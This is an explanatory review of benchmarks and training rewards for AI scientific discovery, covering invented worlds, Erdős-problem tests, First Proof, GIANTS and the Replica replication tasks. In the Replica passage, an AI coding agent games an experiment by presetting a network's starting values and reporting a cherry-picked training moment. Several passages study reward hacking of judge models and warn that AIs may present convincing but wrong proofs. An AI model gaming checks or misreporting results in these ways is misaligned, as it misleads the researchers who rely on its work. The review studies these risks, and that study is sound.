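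When the models could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 could also keep notes on good strategies from earlier runs, it used about 22. Across the models, adding code and notes did surprisingly little on its own to improve the score. The task tests judgment about when to stop, but the definition of a good material is already set, whereas in real materials research it is often in dispute.

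### Altering a known law

A world can also be more like our own, with one law changed. *NewtonBench* (2025) takes this approach because obscure real laws are too scarce to build a large test from. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task uses a modified version of a standard law, and the agent has to find the modified law by experimenting on a simulated system.

To see why this is useful, suppose that gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. For planets on circular orbits, the period would then be proportional to the square of the distance:

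P ∝ D², so D²/P is constant.

BACON would form D/P, then D²/P, and report the correct law one step earlier than it found Kepler's. A language model that recited Kepler's third law would be wrong. Altering a law therefore makes memory useless and also penalises an agent that trusts it over the data, much as reversing the evidence did in Zhang and Li's test on gene activity. The remaining weakness is that a model may guess that the tester has changed an exponent and try the obvious alternatives. This is a good strategy for the test, but there is no reason to expect undiscovered laws to differ from known ones in the same way.

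### What the designers still decide

These methods involve a trade-off between realism and control. Unlearning keeps a real discovery as the target, but nobody can be sure how much the model has forgotten. AInstein's problems are real and recent, but the answers are only descriptions, and two judges disagree about which answers are new. Invented worlds give the tester the most control, because the tester knows the exact answer and no literature contains it, but the target isn't something that science needed to discover.

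In all of them, a person has chosen a question with an answer that the system can reach. ARIA's worlds are fully observable and come with instruments for exploring them, while real scientists may lack the instrument they need or not know that a hidden rule exists. In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) distinguish the "easy problem" of science, which is solving a problem that experts have specified, from the "hard problem", which is coming up with the problem. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that the deepest advances are often new concepts for expressing answers rather than new answers. Albert may have to invent some concepts to describe an unfamiliar chemistry, so invented worlds test this ability more than BACON's ready-made columns did. However, the choice of instruments already suggests which quantities matter.

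A high score in an invented world is therefore good evidence that a system can infer rules from experiments, which a rediscovery score on familiar science often isn't. It is much weaker evidence that the system would choose a question worth studying in a laboratory. Designers could come closer to measuring this ability by adding worlds in which a striking pattern is only noise, or in which the instruments can't reveal the rule, and giving credit to agents that abandon the search. Because the designers wrote the rules, they know which claims are false, so they could measure F, the rate at which a system backs wrong ideas, as easily as T. Measuring F with published findings would take years of laboratory work.

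## Mathematics: solved problems and open problems

The designer of an invented world can recognise a correct answer because they wrote the rules. In mathematics, people can also recognise a correct answer that nobody knew beforehand, because a trained reader can check a proof step by step. A computer can check the proof if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. So testers can give the same model both solved and open problems, and mark its answers without waiting for a clinical trial or for other researchers to publish.

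Solving a given problem is similar to rediscovering an idea, but the problem states what the solver has to prove or calculate, whereas FIRE-Bench's agents had to decide for themselves what their results showed. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) describe proving a given statement as the final and most well-specified stage of mathematical research. Before that, someone has to work out what the question is and often invent the concepts needed to state it.

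### One model, two very different scores

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Each answer is a number or a formula, so a computer can mark it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, runs the test and released a corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest level, in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The score warrants some caution because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, as Abouzaid and colleagues note, has access to some of the problems and solutions.

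*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 that were still open. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

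The two tests also differ in what a model must produce. It can get a Tier 4 answer right without proving it, but the Erdős test requires a proof translated into Lean, and the translation can be a large project in itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

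The budget also affected the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch tracked spending at another model's rates, and the failed attempts that used their whole budget cost more than $540 each. Another attempt disproved Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different totals, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. The disproof cost $405, over the $300 limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. Across all their attempts, including some with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

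Two successes in 68 attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 10% for the success rate. Two successes against the other models' zero would also be weak evidence that Astra is better. But when Epoch reran Astra on the two problems, it solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, so its success on them was not luck.

### Selecting problems for difficulty

The choice of problems makes a system look better on rediscovery tests, which use questions people have managed to answer, and worse on open problems, which people have failed to answer.

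Suppose there are 100 problems, 80 easy and 20 hard, and mathematicians solve 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. That leaves 74 solved problems, of which 72 are easy, and 26 open ones, of which 18 are hard. Take an AI system with the same chances as the mathematicians and no memory of their answers. On average it will solve 88% of the solved problems but only 35% of the open ones. If a curator then picks just the hard open problems, the system's score falls to 10%. The system is equally good at solved and open problems of the same difficulty. It scores lower on the open ones only because mathematicians had already solved most of the easy problems and the curator removed the rest.

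Bloom selected problems this way, aiming for the most difficult and interesting ones still open. Human mathematicians had solved none of the 68 when he picked them. The fall from 97.6% to 3% therefore overstates the failure of transfer, perhaps by a lot. But it doesn't show that transfer is good, because a system that relied on remembering answers would also do much worse on open problems.

A less selective choice of open problems gives a very different result. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT models attempted 200 conjectures randomly sampled from recent preprints. They proposed proofs of 55 and counterexamples to 70, and 84% of these proposals, or about half the sample, passed a review by a language model. No expert checked the proposals, and their mathematical value varied greatly. If half of the accepted ones are wrong, the success rate is still about 26%.

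The number of solved problems also depends on what counts as one problem. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) credits a Google DeepMind system with solving nine Erdős problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the system resolved nine of 353 formal statements. Those nine statements came from seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously solved four.

### Problems solved but not yet published

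First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems between these two extremes. Their answers are known but unpublished, like the cf-PICI result, and experts' failure to solve a problem was not a criterion for choosing it.

The first batch, in February 2026, contained ten questions from the organisers' research, each with a proof of about five pages or less. The organisers posted encrypted answers, let anyone try the questions, and revealed the answers about a week later. They did not grade the attempts or check how much help people had given the models, so the batch produced no score.

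The second batch was a controlled test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. The contributors had already tried the problems on several leading models, none of which solved any. Thirty expert referees then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, the referees rated at least one solution as flawless or needing only minor corrections. This result combines all four systems, so it isn't the success rate of any one of them.

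The systems tended to do best when a problem resembled something already in the literature. Three of them solved Problem 2 by adapting its author's published proof of a similar result, and several solutions reused the author's phrasing without citing the paper. But on Problem 5, one system found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4. The referees also complained that the AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but the hardest ones only briefly.

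The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to twelve pages and changed the scoring. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that referees scored each submission from −1 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as correct. A system that declined to answer got zero, while a bad proof could score below zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this scoring accounts for the effort of reading an incorrect proof. The test therefore gives some information about F, the rate at which a system backs wrong ideas. Siege got three problems right and declined five. Astra got seven right, and ProofCouncil, an academic team's system, got nine.

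Astra has now faced all three kinds of problem:

| Test | Answer known beforehand? | What counts as a solution | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes | Correct final answer | 97.6% |
| First Proof, third batch | Yes, but unpublished | Written proof that referees accept | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No | Lean proof or disproof for at most $300 | 2 of 68 |

Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, so the confidence interval for seven out of ten is wide, from 35% to 93%. Still, Astra did well on research problems whose solutions it could not have read, so memory of the answers can't explain all of its success on set problems. Most of the fall in its score occurs between the second and third rows, where the problems become harder, the answers are unknown, and the proofs have to be in Lean, and it isn't possible to tell from these results how much each of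 these changes contributed.

### Old solutions announced as new

A problem is listed as "open" if the list's maintainer doesn't know of a solution, and the maintainer may have missed one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were already in the literature, Doocs reports, and Weil soon deleted the post. The Decoder likewise reports that the model had found an existing solution and had not developed its own proof.

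Finding a forgotten paper is useful to mathematicians, but it demonstrates search rather than discovery. A forgotten solution also has the same effect as contamination on a test of open problems, and testers may not notice until someone finds the paper. Adamczewski and Bloom add that there is no sharp boundary between retrieving a solution and producing a new one. A model can copy a complete solution, adapt a proof of something similar, or combine known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Choosing famous problems reduces the risk of a forgotten solution, because specialists who have worked on a problem for decades would probably know if someone had solved it.

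### The unit-distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a famous conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid. Because 5² is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², each point well inside a large grid has 12 others exactly 5 units away. If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of five, those distances become 1, and there are about 6n pairs. Larger numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways do better still. Erdős reached about

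n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen for every arrangement of points. OpenAI's model proved that it doesn't. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

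The proof starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose degree, roughly their number of dimensions, keeps increasing. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, presents a checked and simplified version of the argument, and in it Sawin explains why people might have missed it. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one richer number system and use larger and larger numbers from it. This gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever system you pick, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. The model instead kept the size of the numbers fixed and let the degree grow.

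Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. This is much stronger evidence of discovery than any rediscovery score, but it doesn't provide a success rate, because OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the one it had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, call announcements like this a numerator without a denominator.

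### What it is worth to know that a disproof exists

Soon afterwards, the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce the disproof. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked it for a few profound ideas, then asked it to develop one. The essay argues that OpenAI should have tested whether its earlier models could solve the problem before presenting the result as a step up in ability.

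*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second reproduction, by a system of many agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system worked on the problem for 15 rounds after the disproof was public, but it had no internet access, which removed one way it could have found the answer. It arrived at the same central structure in a 22-page draft.

Gowers offers a way to think about how much a hint is worth. He measures the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, along with the time the expert would then need. His first hint for this problem is "Look for a counterexample". On its face, that is one bit of information, because the only other choice is to look for a proof. But it is worth more if the answer is surprising. If experts give the conjecture a probability p of being false, learning that it is false is worth

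−log₂ p

bits. At p = 50% that is one bit, and at p = 5% it is 4.3. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

Knowing the direction is not enough, though. Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed. He considered number systems of increasing degree, but found the idea intimidating because such constructions take a long time to work through and often fail. Someone who knows that a counterexample exists has a reason to keep going when nothing seems to work. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* similarly argues that people would be unlikely to follow such a tedious path without some hint of success.

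Bloom says that a mathematician would have needed to spend significant time on the problem, try seriously to disprove it, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. Ma's prompt supplied the first two and made the third more likely. His result is therefore good evidence that the public model had the necessary knowledge and technical skill, but not that it would have found the disproof unprompted. Similarly, Melanie Matchett Wood says in Alon and colleagues that she believes the nine experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one, but nobody had a particular reason to do so.

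Epoch's test reveals less about the answer than most rediscovery tests do, because a model has to decide whether to prove or disprove each conjecture. Astra's five solutions included both proofs and disproofs.

The reproduction weakens the claim that only OpenAI's internal model could have solved the problem, but the internal model may still have had a large advantage. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the internal model makes such discoveries easier. For example, if the internal model found the disproof unaided in one attempt out of ten and the public model in one out of a thousand, both could solve the problem, but the public model would need a hundred times as many attempts. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. That is the right kind of evidence, but the problem was chosen because the internal model had already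 solved it, which favours that model.

A fairer comparison would run both models on the whole list of problems, with the same budget and no hints. Testers could also tell a model that someone has disproved a conjecture when nobody has, and count how often it produces a convincing but wrong disproof. Without that check, it's hard to know how far to trust a model that succeeds after such a hint.

Repeated attempts would help too. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over $\mathbb R$ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), the model correctly disproved a different conjecture in seven of eight independent trials. In the eighth, the model gave an incomplete argument and did not present it as finished.

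### Hundreds of proofs at once

In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open questions in one day, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

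By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, many of them through this release. That is a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty, solved in about three months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that keeps the count, reports that every model tested so far has a knowledge cutoff earlier than any of these solutions. The 3% from Epoch's first run is best read as a measure of what one model could do in September for $300 a problem, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra were in use by December.

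The release still doesn't show how often OpenAI's model succeeds, because it doesn't list the problems the model failed to solve. The Economist mentions speculation that the proofs were a by-product of training in which the model was rewarded for proving open conjectures. If so, the model may have made a very large number of attempts.

Formal checking also greatly reduces the effort wasted on false leads. A laboratory that follows a system with a high F can spend months on each wrong idea, whereas a wrong proof in Lean uses only computing time because the checker rejects it. In Epoch's main run, 66 of Astra's 68 attempts counted as failures, but no mathematician had to read a mistaken proof. A system with poor judgment about which ideas will work can therefore still be productive in mathematics if it tries enough of them, though it might be nearly useless in biology, where every idea needs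 an experiment.

Written proofs without Lean are closer to the laboratory case, because experts must spend time finding the errors. Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and that mathematicians are not prepared for this.

Even open problems don't test every part of a mathematician's work. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas people pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote Litt as saying that in his work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results on which a larger proof depends) is often much harder than proving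 them.

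## GIANTS: training a model to match the later paper

In mathematics, a proof checker can check a proof nobody has seen before, so developers can reward a model for solving open problems. Most sciences have no equivalent. Developers who want to train a model to generate research ideas often use published papers as the answer key instead. They show the model earlier work, ask it for an idea, and reward it if the idea resembles what researchers later published.

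The doubts about rediscovery tests matter more when the score is a reward, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, while a test leaves the model unchanged. A model might match more papers because it has become better at judging which ideas are sound, or because it has learned which topics are fashionable or which phrasing the judge scores highly. The reward is the same in each case, so if fashion and phrasing are easier to learn, the model will probably learn those. The score could then stop tracking judgment, even if it did so before training.

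### Two papers in, one insight out

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose a later paper's finding from summaries of two earlier works that the paper builds on (its "parents"). They collected 17,839 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2007 and January 2026, all with at least two citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each paper, picked its two parents and explained what combining them made possible. A second Gemini model rewrote the explanation to remove any mention of the later paper, and this version served as the reference finding.

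GIANTS illustrates this with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. One parent paper shows that neural networks can predict promising actions, the other shows that a program can improve by playing against itself, and the insight is to combine the two. Not every target is this central to its paper, because the instructions for picking parents also allow a smaller technique or design choice.

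The training set has 10,335 examples, all from papers about language processing published before July 2023. The test set has 7,504 examples from later papers in 16 fields, including robotics, economics and physics. Of these, 5,294 share neither parent with a training example.

The reward is

r(ŷ) = similarity(ŷ, y*),

where ŷ is the model's proposal, y* is the reference insight, and the similarity is a rating from 1 to 10 by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each pair of parents, the model writes eight proposals. Reinforcement learning then makes each proposal more or less likely according to its advantage,

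A = (r − average of the eight ratings) / standard deviation of the eight ratings.

If the ratings are 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, the two proposals rated 6 have an advantage of +1.4 and the two rated 4 have an advantage of −1.4, so training pushes the model towards the proposals rated 6 and away from those rated 4. The other four have an advantage of zero. If all eight proposals are equally unlike the real paper, they all have an advantage of zero, even if one is an excellent idea.

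A model can learn to exploit the quirks of the judge that rewards it, so He-Yueya and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini 3 Pro, for the main test. This is a sensible precaution, but both judges come from the same family and follow the same instructions, so a flaw in the instructions would affect both. Qwen3-14B, a judge from another family, also ranked the trained model first, but by a smaller margin.

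### What the training changed

He-Yueya and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They trained one version, GIANTS-4B, by reinforcement learning and another simply to imitate the real insights.

| Model | Average rating, all test examples | Average rating, new parents only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 | 4.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 | 4.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 4.75 | 4.87 |
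| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate | 5.01 | 5.10 |
| GIANTS-4B | 5.97 | 6.11 |

The main result is a 34% improvement over Gemini 3 Pro on examples with new parents. The gain over untrained Qwen3-4B is about 25%, and this comparison is more informative because only the training differs. The imitation model also learned what the reference insights look like but gained much less, so familiarity with their format can't explain most of the improvement, though learning what the judge rates highly still could.

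Even after training, the average proposal was not a rediscovery. The judge's instructions describe a rating of 5 or 6 as partial overlap that misses at least one core mechanism or misaligns the assumptions.

GIANTS-4B improved in all 16 fields after training on papers from only one, which suggests that it learned something fairly general about how papers combine ideas. Memorization may also have helped. The July 2023 date applies only to the extra training, and the base model, Qwen3-4B, came out in 2025, so its original training data may already have included many of the test papers. Anything memorized from those papers was already in Qwen3-4B before the extra training, but that training could have taught the model to use it.

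He-Yueya and colleagues also asked two doctoral students to rate 30 pairs of proposals for similarity to the real insight. The students' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the judge's, and excluding ties, they favoured GIANTS-4B over the untrained model in 89.7% of comparisons. In a second study of 15 pairs, the students found GIANTS-4B's proposals clearer and about as complex to carry out. The first study is reasonable evidence that the judge measures similarity, but neither study tested whether the ideas work.

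### What the reward leaves out

A researcher has to decide which earlier papers to combine, but GIANTS gives the model the correct pair. *Known-target discovery benchmarks show reachability, not discovery closure* points out that the people who wrote the parent papers did not know about the later paper, so they could not have planted hints. The choice of parents is still a hint, though, because Gemini picked them after reading the later paper. A library of 1,000 papers contains 499,500 possible pairs, so naming the right one gives the model up to 19 bits of information, measured the way Gowers's hints were. The true figure is probably lower because most pairs are obviously unpromising and some others would also lead to good papers. He-Yueya and colleagues deliberately left out the problem of choosing papers so they could test whether a model could combine them at all.

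The reward also gives little credit to a good idea that differs from the published one. Under the judge's instructions, a "reasonable extension" of the insight is not a match, and a statement that proposes a new framework or direction should get a lower rating. When several later papers have the same two parents, the data set keeps only the most cited. A model that proposed the insight of one of the others would receive little reward, even though researchers had published that insight too.

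In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score proposals more leniently. They compare each proposal with the ten most similar later papers and keep only the best match. They trained models to imitate proposals reconstructed from 2024 papers, and the best model's score against 2025 papers rose from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. They acknowledge that an original idea can still score badly if nobody goes on to publish it, which is true of any time-sliced test.

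The researchers then had a coding agent carry out two of the trained model's high-scoring proposals, with minor human help. One was a prompting method that improved accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.17%, and the other was a way of merging models that also improved on existing methods. These results show that the trained model can produce workable ideas, but showing that the training helped would also require testing proposals from the untrained model. Testing some low-scoring proposals would show whether the score predicts success.

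### Rewarding predicted citations

A reward can also depend on whether an idea looks like one that other researchers would use, rather than on whether it matches a particular follow-up paper. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, first trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. The judge read the titles and abstracts and was rewarded for picking the paper with more citations. The version used in the next stage was right on 80.9% of pairs published in 2025, after the period covered by the training data, compared with 64.7% before training.

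They then used this judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. The model writes a group of G ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its win rate:

r = number of other ideas it beats / (G − 1).

This lets many different ideas score well, so it is less narrow than matching one paper. It also uses some information about which published ideas mattered more. But citations measure how much attention a paper received, and a wrong result on a crowded topic can receive a lot.

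When three other language models voted on which ideas had more potential, the larger trained model beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time. However, a model trained with an ordinary language model as its judge, with no citation training, won 73.0% of the time, so much of the improvement didn't depend on citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas by experiment.

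Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, argue that this kind of judge is sensitive to surface cues, such as a popular topic or the way an abstract phrases its results. The phrasing of results is a particular problem when the judge is used as a reward, because a new idea has no results yet, and a model could raise its reward by writing as though the idea had already worked. Kale and colleagues remove the results and give their judge only the research goal and the idea. The judge predicts which of five citation levels the paper reached, and is right 48.0% of the time, against 27.7% for GPT-5. This removes one shortcut, but the judge is still predicting citations.

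There is a little evidence on whether training on one of these rewards improves performance on another. The larger citation judge rated GIANTS-4B's proposals above the untrained model's in 68% of comparisons, so training a model to match later papers also raised its predicted citations. He-Yueya and colleagues tested the reverse by running a small model trained on predicted citations on their own test, which supplies two parent papers, and it scored well below GIANTS-4B. If training on one approximation of good research carries over only partly to another, it would be optimistic to assume that training on either carries over fully to research itself.

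### Rewarding a good replication

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, reward the experiment rather than the idea. Their task set, Replica, comes from 100 papers in machine learning and its uses in science. The agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a share of one GPU to run an experiment that recreates the figure. Most of the original experiments are too large for these limits, so the agent has to design a smaller version that still tests the claim.

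A language model writes a scoring guide for each task without seeing the missing figure. A coding agent, which does see it, then inspects the code and the record of the run, and gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five points:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original;
- how well the result supports the paper's claim;
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes;
- whether the agent used its computing time well;
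- whether it followed instructions and did not cheat.

The reward is the average of the five, taken over three separate judgings.

This reward can penalise a right answer reached by a bad method, which the similarity and citation rewards can't. In one task, a small neural network at first failed to learn precise timing. OpenAI's Codex set the network's starting values to steer it towards the desired behaviour, then selected a favourable moment in training to report. Faraday, the agent that Falck and colleagues trained, stopped its own coding tool from building the network by hand and found a way to train it properly.

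Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex on 60% of the tasks from fields it had not trained on. But the judge is a weak point, because its rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts. The correlation between two experts' rankings was itself only 0.30. Falck and colleagues had picked the tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

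The paper supplies the question and usually the conclusion, so the reward doesn't measure how well the model chooses either. As with FIRE-Bench, an agent whose careful experiment contradicted the paper would lose marks even if the paper was wrong.

Falck and colleagues argue that filling in the missing details of an experiment is a step towards designing new ones, and that many researchers start by replicating other people's work. To test this, they had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 20 variations on the tasks, with a different data set or claim. The judge scored Faraday above Codex on 19 of them. This is the closest they come to a test of transfer, but they caution that they never checked the judge's scores on invented tasks against human ratings. The invented tasks also had no known right answers, so the result may show only that Faraday still produces what the judge scores highly.

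### Training on known outcomes and testing on new ideas

A similar study with real outcomes would be much more convincing. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Each example contains a goal, such as getting a language model to ignore its safety training, two methods, and the tests that will be used to compare them. The correct answer is the method that performs better on more of the tests.

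Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from earlier papers and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could search earlier papers. Its accuracy rose from 51.4% before training to 77.0% after. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 48.9%.

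A before-and-after comparison like this is stronger evidence than a correlation across models. Wen and colleagues started with one model and changed its training, so the training must have caused the rise. If a comparison of 20 models found that those with higher rediscovery scores also had better new ideas, it would not show that improving one improves the other, because larger models with more training data would probably do better at both.

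It is less clear what the training improved. The researchers asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and counted contradictory answers as wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 30% of pairs and is right on 73% of the rest scores 51%, so training could have raised the score partly by making the answers consistent. The checks for shortcuts are more reassuring. They covered 289 possible cues, such as whether an idea used more advanced mathematics, and when the cue pointed to the losing idea, the system was right 68.5% of the time on average.

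Wen and colleagues then turned to unpublished ideas. An earlier study had collected research ideas from specialists and from an AI system, and researchers had carried out 35 of them, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to beat. Excluding ties left 33 pairs, and the trained system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%.

This comes closer to the required evidence than any of the rewards above, because the model was trained on known results and tested on outcomes it could not have read. But the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 80%, and random guessing would get at least 21 of the 33 pairs right about 8% of the time. Comparison with the untrained model makes the main experiment persuasive and matters most here, but Wen and colleagues don't report the untrained model's score on these pairs.

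### Including the ideas that lost

Every pair in the study by Wen and colleagues includes a losing idea, so a system that approves of everything cannot do well. This partly answers the survivor argument. The published pairs are a weaker answer than the unpublished ones, because the losing method in a paper is often an established one that the researchers used for comparison, and it may have been successful when it was introduced. The study included the 35 unpublished ideas whether or not they had worked, so the losers among them are much more like real false leads.

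Accuracy alone still doesn't show T and F, the rates at which a system backs right and wrong ideas. Suppose the existing method had won 21 of the 33 comparisons. A program that always chose the existing method would score 63.6%, but its T and F would both be zero and it would never find anything new. Reporting results separately for the new ideas that won and those that lost would show whether a system was doing this.

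As in most of the earlier tests, someone had already chosen the question. An idea can also be better than another without being worth a researcher's time.

A 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trains models with only 8 billion parameters on the same kind of comparison, using results from public leaderboards. Leaderboards make it easier to collect many more outcomes, but they cover only research that already has a numerical measure of success.

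### Agreement with researchers before the results

Expert opinion is the obvious substitute when there are no results yet. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how ratings changed when researchers carried out ideas from the earlier study that Wen and colleagues used. Beforehand, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 6.00 for effectiveness and the specialists' ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the averages were 4.13 and 4.78. The AI's ideas had lost their early lead, although the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

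In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measure how well models predict such opinions about AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair one researcher confidently scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed with that preference 77% of the time.

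The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' rates were all within the range expected from guessing. Some of the errors had little to do with research judgment. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this.

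Before discussion, and counting all judgments, not just confident ones, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The 77% is therefore not the accuracy of researchers in general. On most pairs, they had hardly any shared opinion for a model to predict.

A model that agreed perfectly with researchers would still be only as good as they are. A reward based on their preferences would lower F if they can recognise false leads, but would otherwise teach the model their mistakes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, specialists agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, while members of a group of five choosing at random would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The specialists' majorities picked the better idea in 22 of 45 cases.

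## What evidence would show that rediscovery predicts discovery

Some of the systems described so far did well at rediscovery and then found something new, but each lacked a comparison that would link the two. For example, Station's competing systems never attempted its open tasks, and Wen and colleagues did not report how their untrained model performed on unpublished ideas. Four studies could supply these comparisons.

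| Study | Result that would support transfer | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Score many systems on known findings, then on open questions | Rediscovery predicts success on open questions among systems of similar general ability | The link disappears after adjusting for general ability |
| Train one copy of a model on rediscovery and another on a matched task | The rediscovery copy gives more answers that hold up | The copies do about equally well, or the rediscovery copy does worse |
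| Mix failed ideas with successful ones | Systems that back more of the right ideas also reject more of the wrong ones | Systems that back more of the right ideas also back more of the wrong ones |
| Repeat a rediscovery task with less and less information | Scores stay well above guessing, and the systems that need least help do best on open questions | Scores fall to the level of a simple guess |

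### Scoring many systems twice

In the most direct study, researchers would give a group of systems the same rediscovery test and then the same open questions. They would set the questions and judging rules in advance, and record each system's final answers before anyone checked them. Bisht and colleagues propose a public repository where AI systems would have to register their hypotheses before any simulation or automated laboratory test. An agent's software could register hypotheses automatically, with much less work than human scientists need to do it. A register would also stop developers from leaving out the answers that failed.

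Because more capable systems will probably do better at both tasks, the researchers also need a measure of general ability, such as an average score on ordinary benchmarks. They can then calculate the partial correlation, which is the link that remains between two scores after adjusting for a third:

(r_RO − r_RG × r_OG) / √((1 − r_RG²)(1 − r_OG²)).

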